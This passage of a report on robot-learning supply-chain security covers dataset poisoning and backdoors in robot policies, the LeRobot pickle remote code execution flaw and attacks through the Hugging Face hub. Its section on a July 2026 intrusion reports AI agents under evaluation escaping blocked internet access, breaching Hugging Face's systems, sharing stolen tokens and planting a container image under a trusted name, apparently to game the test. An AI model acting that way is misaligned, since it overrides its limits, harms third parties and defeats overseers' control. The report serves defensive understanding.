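Other attacks leave no such mismatch. Huang and colleagues' poisoned demonstrations were valid recordings of successful movements, so probably only a comparison with the instruction would reveal them. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack that changes only the model's visual input and keeps the correct actions, so checking the actions would not help. Poisoning about 2.3% of the training data was enough for a strong backdoor.

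A laboratory could also retrain its policy without one contributor's episodes and compare the results. Checking every contributor to Fang and colleagues' pool this way would take 377 rounds of training, and the comparisons would not reveal a backdoor unless the tests happened to include the trigger.

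## The remote code execution flaw in LeRobot

LeRobot had a remote code execution flaw in asynchronous inference, a feature that lets a robot and its policy run on separate machines. A flaw of this kind in shared code may let an attacker run commands on a builder's computer, which can be a more direct way to reach the robot than poisoning data or weights.

### Why the robot and its policy run on separate machines

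Inference means running a trained model. In the simplest setup, the robot sends the policy a camera image, waits for some actions, carries them out and waits again. Large policies make the pauses longer and often need a graphics card that the robot's own computer lacks. *Asynchronous Inference*, a page in Hugging Face's LeRobot documentation, puts the memory needed at 14 GB for π0 and about 2 GB for SmolVLA.

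LeRobot therefore divides the work between two programs. The policy server runs the model, usually on a machine with a powerful graphics card. The robot client runs on the computer connected to the motors. They communicate in four steps:

1. The server starts without a policy. When the client connects, it tells the server which type of policy and which checkpoint to load.
2. The client sends an observation, which includes camera images and joint positions.
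3. The server runs the policy and returns a batch of actions, 50 by default.
4. The robot works through the batch. When the number of remaining actions falls to a set fraction, the client sends a new observation and later blends the new actions with the ones still waiting.

The arm can keep moving while the server calculates, which is the main benefit that Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes. If the arm carries out 30 actions per second, a batch of 50 lasts about 1.7 seconds. If the client requests more actions when half the batch remains, the server has about 0.8 seconds to reply before the arm runs out.

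Cadene and colleagues present asynchronous inference as one of LeRobot's main features. The *Async Inference* guide from Trossen Robotics, a robot arm maker, recommends it for slow VLA models such as π0 and SmolVLA.

### How opening a message could run code

To send an observation over a network, a program has to turn it into a string of bytes, and the receiving program has to rebuild it. LeRobot used pickle for this. A pickle is in effect a small program for rebuilding a Python object, and its instructions can call functions, including ones that run system commands.

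The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25874 in the CVE catalogue, a public list of software vulnerabilities. According to the catalogue entry, MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), both the server and the client loaded pickles that arrived over a connection without authentication or encryption. Anyone who could reach the server's network port could therefore send it a message containing commands, and the server would run them while loading the message, without any action from the robot's owner.

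SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874* explains that the server checked the type of the policy settings it received only after unpickling them. The server would reject a malicious message and return an error, but the command in the message would already have run.

The robot's computer was also at risk, because its client unpickled the actions that the server sent. A malicious or compromised server could therefore run code on the computer that controls the motors. An attacker who could alter traffic between the two machines could do the same, because the connection was unencrypted.

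Who can reach a server depends on how its owner set it up. The commands in Hugging Face's documentation use the address 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach, so someone who copies them exactly is fairly safe from outsiders. To run the policy on a separate machine, however, the owner must either use an address that other machines can reach or set up a protected tunnel. A reachable address carries a modest risk on a home network with two computers, but a much greater one on a shared university network or the open internet.

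### Demonstrated attacks and possible physical harm

Two security companies have demonstrated the attack on the server. Resecurity's *CVE-2026-25874* describes a test on an unmodified copy of LeRobot 0.4.3, with the server set to accept connections from other machines. A malicious message sent from the same computer made the server copy a system file. SecureLayer7 used the flaw to run a command with full administrator rights inside a container, an isolated environment for running software. These tests leave little doubt that the flaw gives an attacker control of the server program.

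Neither company describes a test with a robot. SecureLayer7 based its warning about the client on reading the code. That is good evidence that the client is vulnerable, but nobody has shown an arm moving dangerously because of the flaw. The Hacker News lists physical safety risks among the possible consequences, and Resecurity warns of unsafe movement if a real robot is connected.

These warnings are reasonable. An attacker who controls the server could replace the policy's actions, and the client would pass the replacements to the arm. An attacker who controls the client's computer could bypass LeRobot and send commands straight to the motors. Speed or position limits in the Python code would then offer little protection, but limits built into the motors and an emergency stop that cuts the power could still work.

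The harm this flaw could do depends on the robot. An SO-101 is small, but LeRobot also runs on larger machines. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.5.0* (2026) announced full support for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and that version still had the flaw.

There is no public evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw outside a test. In an assessment dated 24 April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed only a proof of concept, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software. In June, Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25874* gave an EPSS score of 0.002, a statistical estimate that attackers had a 0.2% chance of exploiting the flaw in the next 30 days. The score does not measure the danger to an owner whose server is already exposed, and a small laboratory might never notice an attack.

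Nobody has published a reliable count of exposed servers. CipherWatch (2026) mentions a search that found about 340 on the internet but does not identify who ran it, and no other source confirms the figure. Such a search would also miss servers on private networks, where a student or an infected office computer could still reach them.

### What the severity scores leave out

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score for the flaw of 9.3 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 9.8 under version 3. Both scores count as critical. The attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, and gives the attacker full access to the vulnerable system.

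Neither score accounts for the robot arm's movement. CVSS 4.0 separates harm to the vulnerable system from harm to other systems connected to it. VulnCheck, the security company that scored the flaw, entered "none" for harm to other systems and left the optional safety field undefined. The "none" is hard to justify, because the server's purpose is to control a robot on another machine. Leaving the safety field undefined is easier to defend, because the same library can control a simulated arm, a desktop arm or a humanoid. Filling it in would not change the score, so the owner has to work out separately what the robot could hit and who might be nearby.

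In an earlier flaw, the remote-control code for LeKiwi, a small wheeled robot, lacked authentication in LeRobot versions up to 0.3.3 (GCVE, 2025). The flaw scored only 5.3 under CVSS 4.0, partly because the attacker has to be on the local network and the expected harm to the computer is low. But if the unprotected connection accepts movement commands, as the affected file's name suggests, an attacker could move the robot without running any code on its computer. According to the same record, Hugging Face did not respond to an early report of the flaw.

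### From the first report to version 0.6.0

The Hacker News reports that a researcher known as chenpinji told the LeRobot team about the pickle flaw in December 2025. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, replied in January. The team acknowledged the risk and said this part of the code was experimental and needed to be almost entirely rewritten. Palma added that LeRobot had mainly been a research and prototyping tool, so "deployment security hasn't been a strong focus until now". Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck found the flaw independently and later published further details.

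Palma's explanation is plausible for code that began as a prototype, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the flaw in later releases, since Hugging Face was encouraging people to use the feature with real robots. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists nine affected versions, from 0.3.2 to 0.5.1.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | chenpinji reports the flaw | The Hacker News |
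| January 2026 | The LeRobot team acknowledges the risk | The Hacker News |
| 6 February 2026 | VulnCheck reserves a CVE number | MITRE |
| 27 February 2026 | The flaw becomes public | MITRE |
| 9 March 2026 | Hugging Face announces version 0.5.0, which still has the flaw | Hugging Face; OSV |
| 23 April 2026 | VulnCheck publishes the CVE entry | MITRE |
| 7 July 2026 | Hugging Face announces version 0.6.0 | Hugging Face |
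| 16 July 2026 | OSV updates its entry but names no fixed version | OSV |

The proposed fix is pull request 3048, a suggested change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* states that a fix is planned for version 0.6.0. At least six months passed between chenpinji's report and that release.

The public advisories and release announcement do not establish whether 0.6.0 contains the fix. Hugging Face's announcement does not mention the flaw, but this is weak evidence that the fix is missing, because the announcement refers to hundreds of bug fixes and the full list is elsewhere.

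The vulnerability databases don't confirm that Hugging Face delivered the promised fix in 0.6.0 either. They give 0.5.1 as the last affected version, which could suggest that 0.6.0 is safe. But the change history at NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, shows that VulnCheck set this limit on 23 April, more than ten weeks before the 0.6.0 announcement. PT Security's *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* describes versions before 0.6.0 as vulnerable, but it also used that boundary before the new version came out.

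An owner can check for the flaw in the installed copies of policy_server.py and robot_client.py. If either file still uses pickle to load data from the network, the flaw remains. The pull request also adds safe_serialization.py, so finding that file would be a good sign. Its absence would not prove that the flaw remains, since the maintainers might have fixed it another way.

Until an owner has checked, the safest choice is to run both programs on one machine and keep the port closed to other machines. If the robot needs a separate server, a virtual private network (an encrypted connection between approved machines) can keep strangers out. Resecurity also recommends running the server in a restricted container without administrator rights, which limits the damage if an attacker gets in.

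Owners who rely on automatic warnings might not have received one. GCVE's *GHSA-F7VJ-73PM-M822* (2026) reproduces GitHub's advisory as it stood on 23 April. GitHub had not reviewed the advisory, and its list of affected packages was empty, so a tool that compares a company's installed packages with that list would have found no match.

### Why safetensors did not prevent the flaw

Hugging Face already had a safer format than pickle. According to the Linux and open-source news site LWN, the company designed safetensors with EleutherAI and Stability AI. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that a safetensors file contains a short text header followed by raw numbers. The file holds no instructions to run, so loading it cannot execute code.

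Developers use safetensors mainly to store model weights. A company could download a checkpoint in this format, confirm its hash and load it safely, but still expose its computer by running the checkpoint on LeRobot's policy server. Even though the weights are harmless, an attacker could send the server a malicious pickle over the network.

Safetensors alone also cannot replace pickle in these messages. An observation can contain text and timing information as well as images and joint positions, and the message that selects a policy consists mostly of settings. Developers who avoid pickle have to define a format for all of this. Pickle can pack almost any Python object with one line of code, which is probably why it appealed to people writing a prototype.

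Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes another safeguard, in which the hub scans uploaded pickle files and shows users what outside code the files call, so they can look for anything suspicious. The scan could not have caught this attack because messages between a robot and its server never pass through the hub.

A different tool, Bandit, which searches Python code for common security mistakes, does warn about opening pickles from untrusted sources. LeRobot's developers had added comments to the relevant lines telling Bandit to ignore them. Resecurity takes this as proof that the developers knew the risk. The comments show that somebody chose to silence the warning, but not whether that person expected strangers to reach the server. The choice would have been understandable for a prototype on one desk, but the developers needed to reconsider it once other people began using the feature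 over networks.

Pull request 3048 would replace pickle with safetensors for arrays of numbers and with JSON, a plain-text data format, for everything else. Each message would also carry a type label, and the receiving program would reject a message with the wrong label. SecureLayer7 argues convincingly that this removes the flaw, since neither format has a way to call a function.

The connection can still be unsafe for the robot even if the message format is safe. SecureLayer7's account of the fix doesn't mention authentication or encryption. Without them, a stranger could still pose as the server and send the arm harmful joint positions, which the client would read normally because they would be ordinary numbers in a valid message. The client also chooses the policy, so a stranger posing as a client might be able to make the server load a different checkpoint, including a backdoored one.

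### Simulation environments loaded as code

LeRobot's EnvHub lets users load simulation environments from the Hugging Face Hub. An environment is a program that creates the virtual objects, moves them and decides whether the robot has completed its task, so loading one runs the uploader's code. Changing the file format would not help, because the user wants the code to run.

LWN reports that researchers have found malware hidden in the pickle files of models on sharing platforms. An attacker who uploads an environment doesn't need to hide code in a data file, because users already expect the upload to contain a program. As of version 0.6.0, environment packages also register themselves with LeRobot after installation, which saves users a step but removes a moment when they might have looked at the code.

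The user can read the code and then download exactly that revision, so the uploader cannot change it afterwards. But malicious code can be hard to recognise, so it is safer to run an unfamiliar environment in a container that has no passwords and no access to the motors. This precaution is easy to take because a simulation does not need a real arm.

### A similar policy server with a warning

RLlib, the collection of reinforcement-learning tools in Ray, includes a policy server with a similar weakness. Ray is an open-source library for running programs across many machines. According to its code documentation, the policy server is "not meant to be publicly exposed", and anyone who can communicate with it can run code on the machine.

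A copy of LeRobot's documentation from late August 2026 explains how to connect the robot and server over a network but has no such warning. With one, owners would have known to keep strangers from reaching the port during the months when they had no corrected version to install.

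## Hugging Face as a point of attack

Even if builders block outside access to the policy server, they still have to load files made by strangers, most of them from the Hugging Face Hub. An attacker can imitate a trusted account there, get past the upload checks, or break into the platform itself.

### What the platform does with an upload

Every dataset or model on the hub has a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. Its address consists of the account name and the repository name. A program that downloads from this address normally gets the latest version, but it can also specify an exact revision by an identifier calculated from the contents.

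According to its security documentation, Hugging Face scans uploaded files with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and checks them for passwords and access tokens left in by mistake. It also shows results from other companies' scanners alongside its own pickle scan results. None of these tools checks for poisoned episodes or for backdoors in checkpoints.

The hub also opens many uploaded datasets on its own servers to show the first rows on each dataset's page. These previews help people choose among thousands of small robot datasets, but they mean that Hugging Face, like its users, loads data made by strangers.

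### A fake OpenAI model at the top of the trending list

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By early May, an account called Open-OSS was offering a repository with the same name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the fake page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. The Hacker News reports that the page told users to run the script themselves. A safe file format for the weights would not have helped, because the malware did not depend on them.

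The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these figures almost certainly inflated, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* attributes most of the likes to automated accounts. Hugging Face removed the repository. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who ran the script.

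A high download count is weak evidence of a file's origin because the counter records requests, and one program can make thousands of them. A high count can also attract real users, whose downloads make the page look more trustworthy. Even a count that excluded automated downloads would show only that many people had chosen the file, and many of them may have relied on the count when choosing it.

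Faking popularity would take much less effort in robotics. The average SO-100 or SO-101 dataset in Cadene and colleagues' count had 66 downloads, so a few hundred automated requests would make a malicious dataset look unusually popular. Within 18 hours, the fake OpenAI repository's download counter reached about two-fifths of the combined total for all the SO-100 and SO-101 datasets in that count.

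Attackers can also register the name of an organisation that has no account on the hub yet. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* described this method in 2024, well before the fake Privacy Filter appeared. A small robot manufacturer that has never used the hub would be easy to imitate, since there would be no genuine page to compare with the fake one. A builder who doesn't check a digital signature can at least follow the link from the manufacturer's own website instead of searching the hub for its name.

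### Old addresses with new owners

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls Model Namespace Reuse. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that when an author deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else can register the same name. The new owner can then create a model at the old address, and any program that still downloads from that address will get the new files.

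The same thing can happen after an author transfers a model to another account and gives up the old name. This is harder to notice because the old address may redirect to the new one for a while. SecurityWeek reports that Unit 42 demonstrated the attack against Google and Microsoft products, so large companies had also relied on names alone. Unit 42 told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem, but wrote that it remained a threat to anyone who fetches models only by name. Hugging Face may have tightened its rules since.

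Unit 42 studied models, but dataset addresses have the same form. If a contributor to SmolVLA's training data deleted their account and Hugging Face released the username, someone else could register it and upload different recordings to the address in the developers' list. A laboratory trying to reproduce SmolVLA could then download those recordings. If the laboratory had recorded the exact revision and requested it, it would get an error instead, because the new repository would not contain that revision.

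There appears to be no public report of a malicious upload to Hugging Face aimed specifically at robotics users. The fake Privacy Filter threatened anyone who ran it on Windows, including robot builders, but it was not designed for robots. The lack of reports is better evidence against a targeted attack using ordinary malware than against one using poisoned data, because antivirus companies look for password stealers on the hub every day, while nobody is known to check robot datasets there systematically for backdoors.

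### Checks that attackers could avoid

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's pickle scanner had not flagged as unsafe. The attacker had put the malicious instructions near the start of a file that was damaged further on. The scanner stopped with an error when it reached the damage, but Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones first. Hugging Face removed the models, and the scanner's developers changed it to handle damaged files.

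That gap closed more than a year ago, but a scanner still has to read a file the same way as the program that will later open it. Any difference between the two may let an attacker evade the scanner.

A more recent case involved flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image and video generators of the same kind as NVIDIA's Cosmos world models. The library is therefore relevant to laboratories that make synthetic episodes. Some repositories contain Python code as well as weights, and Diffusers is supposed to refuse to run this code unless the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting, which is off by default.

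OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes three ways around this protection. All three existed because the developers had put the check in the function that downloads a model rather than at the point where the library loads the code. Code that arrived by another route, such as a custom component in a copy already on the user's disk, could therefore run without permission. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

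OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) covers a related flaw, in which Diffusers left a gap between checking a repository and loading it. An attacker who controlled the repository could keep it harmless during the check and add malicious code before it loaded. The attack requires good timing, which helps explain the lower score of 7.5. Version 0.38.0, released in May 2026, fixed both flaws.

Requesting an exact revision should protect a user against the timing attack, because that revision cannot change between the two steps. It would not have helped with the misplaced check if the revision already contained malicious code. LeRobot's policy server had a similar ordering problem, since it unpickled a message before checking its type. In both libraries, the developers had written a check for dangerous input, but the dangerous operation could run before the check or without it.

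### The intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face had already suffered a serious intrusion in 2024. In *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, Gülen (2024) reported unauthorised access to secrets belonging to Spaces, the small applications that users run on the hub. Such secrets include the keys that an application uses to reach other services.

The intrusion of July 2026 went much further. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents that could run commands and take many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and tried to block their internet access, but they got access anyway.

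The agents uploaded datasets designed to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software, then used credentials from the compromised machines to reach other systems. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report that the agents went from running code in one part of a server to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

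In its August 2026 report, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. Neither explanation involves an interest in robots, so the intrusion is weak evidence of whether a deliberate attacker with the same access would have left robot data alone.

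Both OpenAI and Hugging Face had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test but decided that they did not need to stop it. The article also covers other missed signs. At Hugging Face, several security systems detected parts of the attack, but nobody connected them while it was happening, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze.

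### Whether the agents altered public files

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the intrusion ended, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, and OpenAI's report a month later give more details. The table combines the main findings.

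| What the agents reached | What they did | Changes found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that process datasets | Ran code on 41 of them | Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines | OpenAI; Hugging Face |
| Customers' datasets | Read five, apparently connected with the security tests | None reported | Schneier on Security |
| An internal database | Read it | No writes | noze |
| Private source code | Downloaded four repositories and modified one | Hugging Face never merged or released the change | OpenAI |
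| Published packages and container images | Gained write access to source code | Published files match their expected hashes | noze |
| Public dataset repositories | Stored commands, results and stolen data in them | Yes, but no reported damage to other people's training data | OpenAI |

The figure of five datasets comes from Hugging Face's own summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces. An early review had counted three, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The figure counts only the customer content the agents read, and they reached far more inside the company. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions a single secret object containing 136 keys, although Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores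 of credentials and keys.

The agents did write to public datasets (last row of the table), which complicates Hugging Face's statement about tampering. OpenAI found that they used a public dataset on the hub to exchange commands and results with the compromised servers. They also took over a public dataset repository to store a private archive, which they had encrypted and split into five parts. Hugging Face's statement can still be right if "tampering" means changing material that other people rely on. None of the published accounts describes an altered robot dataset or checkpoint.

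Hugging Face has good evidence that its own software was not altered. It could check its published packages and container images against their known hashes, and it also reviewed its source code for unauthorised changes. According to Noze's summary, this review found none, but OpenAI later described the modified private repository and a draft request to merge the change. The two accounts are consistent if Hugging Face meant that no unauthorised change remained or reached users.

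Establishing the same thing for users' files is harder. Noze mentions no hash comparison for the datasets and checkpoints on the hub. Hugging Face could search its logs for suspicious writes, and the absence of writes to the internal database is reassuring, but a change made with a user's own credentials can look like an ordinary upload.

On 10 July, one of the agents found access tokens belonging to 14 users in a public dataset on the hub, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the tokens with the other agents. Either the search for exposed secrets had missed these tokens or nobody had acted on its warnings. Someone with a contributor's token could add poisoned episodes to a well-known dataset under the contributor's real name, which would be more convincing than using an imitation account and would not require breaking into Hugging Face.

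A builder who recorded a file's hash before July can compare it with the current one, and a dataset's owner can check the repository's history for changes they did not make. People who always download the latest version and keep no record have no earlier hash to compare. A laboratory's local copies of checkpoints could also be replaced, even if the originals on the hub were intact. During the same tests, an agent put its own container image into OpenAI's internal store under the name of a trusted one, though OpenAI found no evidence that any of its machines ran the replacement.

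Outside confirmation is limited. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, and they concentrated on how the agents worked together. Their analysis is therefore useful evidence about the attackers' behaviour, but much weaker evidence about the integrity of the hub's files.

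### Repairs after the intrusion

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its data-processing software, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It advised all users to replace their access tokens, which includes any token stored on a robot's computer so that LeRobot can upload episodes.

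One of the mistakes behind the intrusion was an ordinary misconfiguration that, according to Noze, gave a shared system account full administrator rights over several groups of machines. Better review of permissions could have limited the damage even if the agents had still found the flaws in the data-processing software.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but they blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending stolen passwords to other companies. Help Net Security reports that NVIDIA used the episode to argue for open models when it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July.

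### NVIDIA's purchase of the hub

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported in a headline that month that the purchase was still in progress and that NVIDIA had promised to leave the platform open. That promise leaves much undecided, including who will control the hub's security rules.

If the purchase goes through, one company, NVIDIA, will sell the chips that many laboratories train on, publish models for robots, and run the main site where builders find models and data. If a researcher then found a backdoor in an NVIDIA checkpoint, NVIDIA would have to decide whether to put a warning on its own model's page. It might handle this well, but an independent hub would have less reason to delay. Rival developers may also hesitate to keep unpublished models in private repositories that a competitor owns.

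If NVIDIA connects the two companies' internal systems, an attacker with a stolen administrator password could move from one company's systems to the other's. Keeping the systems separate would limit this risk but give up some of the savings that companies usually expect from a merger.

The case for NVIDIA's involvement is that Hugging Face hosts a large amount of material uploaded by others and needs more security work than its users directly pay for. NVIDIA can afford specialists to review permissions, watch for intrusions at weekends and test the software that opens uploaded datasets. It also has a commercial reason to do this work, since a poisoned robot model on the hub could damage confidence in the machines that run on its chips.

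Money alone does little to guarantee security. OpenAI had far greater resources than Hugging Face, but its staff still let the ExploitGym test continue after the warning in June. Builders already depended heavily on the hub before NVIDIA made its offer, so the purchase creates less of the concentration than it might seem to. The conflict of interest is new, and extra security staff would not remove it. Outside audits could help if NVIDIA let the auditors examine its models on the same terms as everyone else's and publish their findings.

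## Tracing where robot training data came from

A matching hash can confirm only that a dataset pooled from strangers' uploads is the same one somebody assembled, regardless of who owns the hub. A builder who wants to know whose recordings are in it, and what other people changed, needs a record that follows each episode through every copy. The dataset used to train SmolVLA is a good test of how much of that record survives.

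### How 481 uploads became one corpus

*SmolVLA* reports selecting 481 community datasets from the hub by robot type, number of episodes, overall quality and frame coverage. The datasets contain about 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames. None of the selection criteria concerns who made the recordings or on what terms.

The published list of datasets includes pairs such as aractingi/push_cube_reward_data and aractingi/push_cube_reward_data_cropped_resized. The names suggest that the second is an edited copy of the first. If so, the corpus contains some recordings twice. A laboratory that had to withdraw such a recording would need to find both copies, and a poisoned episode would appear twice in the training data.

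Many uploads had poor labels. Some had no task description, and others had a placeholder such as "task desc" or a command as short as "Hold" or "Up". The name images.laptop could refer to an overhead camera, a side camera or one mounted on the robot's wrist. Hugging Face also found episodes with only one frame, gaps where someone had deleted data files without renumbering the rest, and datasets for the same robot with different numbers of action values.

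The developers corrected the descriptions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small vision-language model. For each dataset, they gave it representative frames and the contributor's own description, and asked for one short sentence about the arm's main action, starting with a verb and no longer than 30 characters. One of the prompt's own examples, "Pick up the cube and place it in the box", breaks this limit with 40 characters. The limit also leaves little room for a colour or a destination.

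They matched each camera to a standard view by hand, giving priority to the top, wrist and side views, and renamed them OBS_IMAGE_1 to OBS_IMAGE_3. They did not use any other views in training. To check a match later, a user needs both the camera's old name and its new one.

Rewriting a task description can destroy evidence of poisoning. In the GoBA attack, the main clue was that the arm handled a different object from the one in the instruction. If a whole dataset consisted of such episodes, a model asked to describe the arm's main action might well write "Pick up the box", and nobody could see afterwards that the contributor's text had mentioned soup. If only a few episodes were poisoned, the new description would probably match the clean majority, and the mismatch would remain in the poisoned ones. The contributor's text also went directly into the prompt, so a contributor could have tried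 to give the model instructions there, though there is no report of anyone doing so.

### Following a corrected instruction back to its contributor

Hugging Face has released part of the corpus as *community dataset v1*, a pooled copy of 128 datasets from 55 contributors. It has a folder for each contributor and a subfolder for each dataset, so a user who finds an odd instruction can see which account it came from, open the original upload on the hub and compare the two descriptions.

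This works only while the original is still available and unchanged. SmolVLA's list identifies each dataset by account and name but not by revision, so if the contributor has since edited the description, the user cannot tell which version the developers started from. If the contributor has deleted the dataset, the user has no original to compare against.

The history of the pooled copy, Hugging Face's *community_dataset_v1*, does little to show who recorded the data. Its hub page lists one contributor for the folder "roboticshack", a Hugging Face employee who used a bulk upload tool. Only the folder's name points to the people who recorded the arm. One dataset in the folder is called team-7-left-arm-grasp-motor, which suggests that several teams shared the account, perhaps at a hackathon, so even the account name may not identify a person.

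It is also unclear who corrected a given description. *SmolVLA* describes automatic rewriting, while Hugging Face's notes on the 128 datasets mention manual curation of the task descriptions. Both can be true if people checked the model's sentences. Storing each original description beside its replacement, with the name of the person or model that wrote the replacement, would have made this clear and taken almost no extra space.

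Each further copy of a collection can lose datasets. *Community Dataset v1 (v3.0)*, a conversion to the newer LeRobot format, has 119 datasets from 52 contributors, which is nine datasets and three contributors fewer than the original. A user would have to compare the folder lists to find out which datasets are missing. Hugging Face's larger collection, *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, pools 791 uploaded datasets from 235 contributors and covers 46 types of robot.

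Licences are harder to trace than names. The pooled copy of 128 datasets has one licence label, Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The next collection, Hugging Face's *community dataset v2*, has the same label, but its card includes a warning that individual datasets may have additional attribution terms. Hugging Face can pass on only the rights that each contributor granted, so a company that wants to sell a robot trained on this data would still have to check the original uploads.

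### Licences in the RoboJev training data

The training data for RoboJev, the model that judges whether a robot has succeeded, was copied more times than SmolVLA's. Josef Chen, an independent researcher, built the model and then audited its data. He had scripts and saved files that an outsider would lack, but an outside check would still be useful.

More than half of the training records in *RoboJev* (28,170 of 52,598) came through RBM-1M, a collection that another team assembled for a robot-scoring model called Robometer. The dataset SOAR, for example, went from the researchers who recorded it to the Robometer team, who converted it, and then to Chen. Its identifier in RBM-1M is jesbu1_soar_rfm_soar_rfm. The first part, "jesbu1", appears to be the account of the person who prepared the copy, not the dataset's creator, since other identifiers start with "ykorkmaz" and Yigit Korkmaz is one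 of Robometer's authors.

Chen found that the RBM-1M copies of SOAR, AutoEval and FINO-Net have no explicit licence. The originals may have licences that someone dropped during conversion. The missing licence matters most for SOAR, which supplied 6,000 training records, because Chen used the other two datasets only to validate the model.

Adding up the record counts by licence gives a picture of the whole training set:

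| Sources | Licence in the audit | Training records | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| RoboReward, ViFailback, DROID, RoboArena and four smaller sources | One named licence each | 26,773 | 50.9% |
| LeRobot community uploads | None listed for the group | 13,934 | 26.5% |
| SOAR | None explicit in the copy | 6,000 | 11.4% |
| Open X-Embodiment | Differs by source | 4,691 | 8.9% |
| Failsafe and RACER | None listed | 1,200 | 2.3% |

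Only about half of the records come from a source with a single named licence. Even for that half, the terms are not fully certain, because its largest source, RoboReward, draws on various robot data, and a compilation's licence does not settle the terms of everything in it. Chen released the model under Apache 2.0 and listed the gaps, without assuming that public data is free to redistribute. This disclosure is more transparent than a licence label alone, but it does not resolve the licensing questions for a company that wants to use the model.

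Several community datasets that Chen used are no longer public, and the released files do not include a full list of the community training sources. On 24 October 2026, a day after he released the model, Chen recorded where the RBM-1M files were stored. He had not fixed the revision when he downloaded the data, so this record describes the collection on that day and may not match the files he trained on.

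The audit also corrected an error in the early release notes that someone reading only the notes would have had no reason to suspect. The notes attributed the labels for community videos to agreement between two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each shown ten frames. The script Chen actually ran required agreement between Sol and GPT-6 Astra on four frames, and used Opus as a veto where its answer was available. The saved label file contained 11,387 entries, the same number the run had used, which supports the script's account.

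Another discrepancy concerns the model RoboJev started from. Its description uses the name Qwen3.8, but its configuration file lists the architecture as Qwen3.5. Chen reports both and does not claim to know which foundation model RoboJev is built on. A builder worried about a backdoored base model would want to know which one it is.

The project's best-documented images are those in its figures. For each frame shown, Chen published a hash, the dataset's address, the episode number and the frame's position in the video. A table with the same details for 52,598 training records would be small compared with the videos.

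Chen used surviving account names to keep test videos from influencing the training. He removed all training examples from the 106 account owners whose recordings appeared in his human-labelled test set. A laboratory that discovered a malicious contributor could remove that person's recordings in the same way, if its copy of the data still included the account names.

### Open X-Embodiment and its converted copies

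Open X-Embodiment is the best-known pooled collection of academic robot data. Described in a 2023 paper, it combines 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and includes more than a million recorded attempts by 22 types of robot. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 demonstrations from the collection, so a fault in it can reach many of the models described in earlier sections.

Using the datasets together required converting them to one format, RLDS. Ten of the 23 Open X-Embodiment entries in RoboJev's training set show this conversion in their names, which end in "converted_externally_to_rlds". A recording from one of these ten therefore went from its laboratory to an outside conversion, then to Open X-Embodiment, then to RBM-1M and finally to RoboJev. An error in any conversion, such as a swapped camera or a wrong sign on a joint angle, would pass to every later stage.

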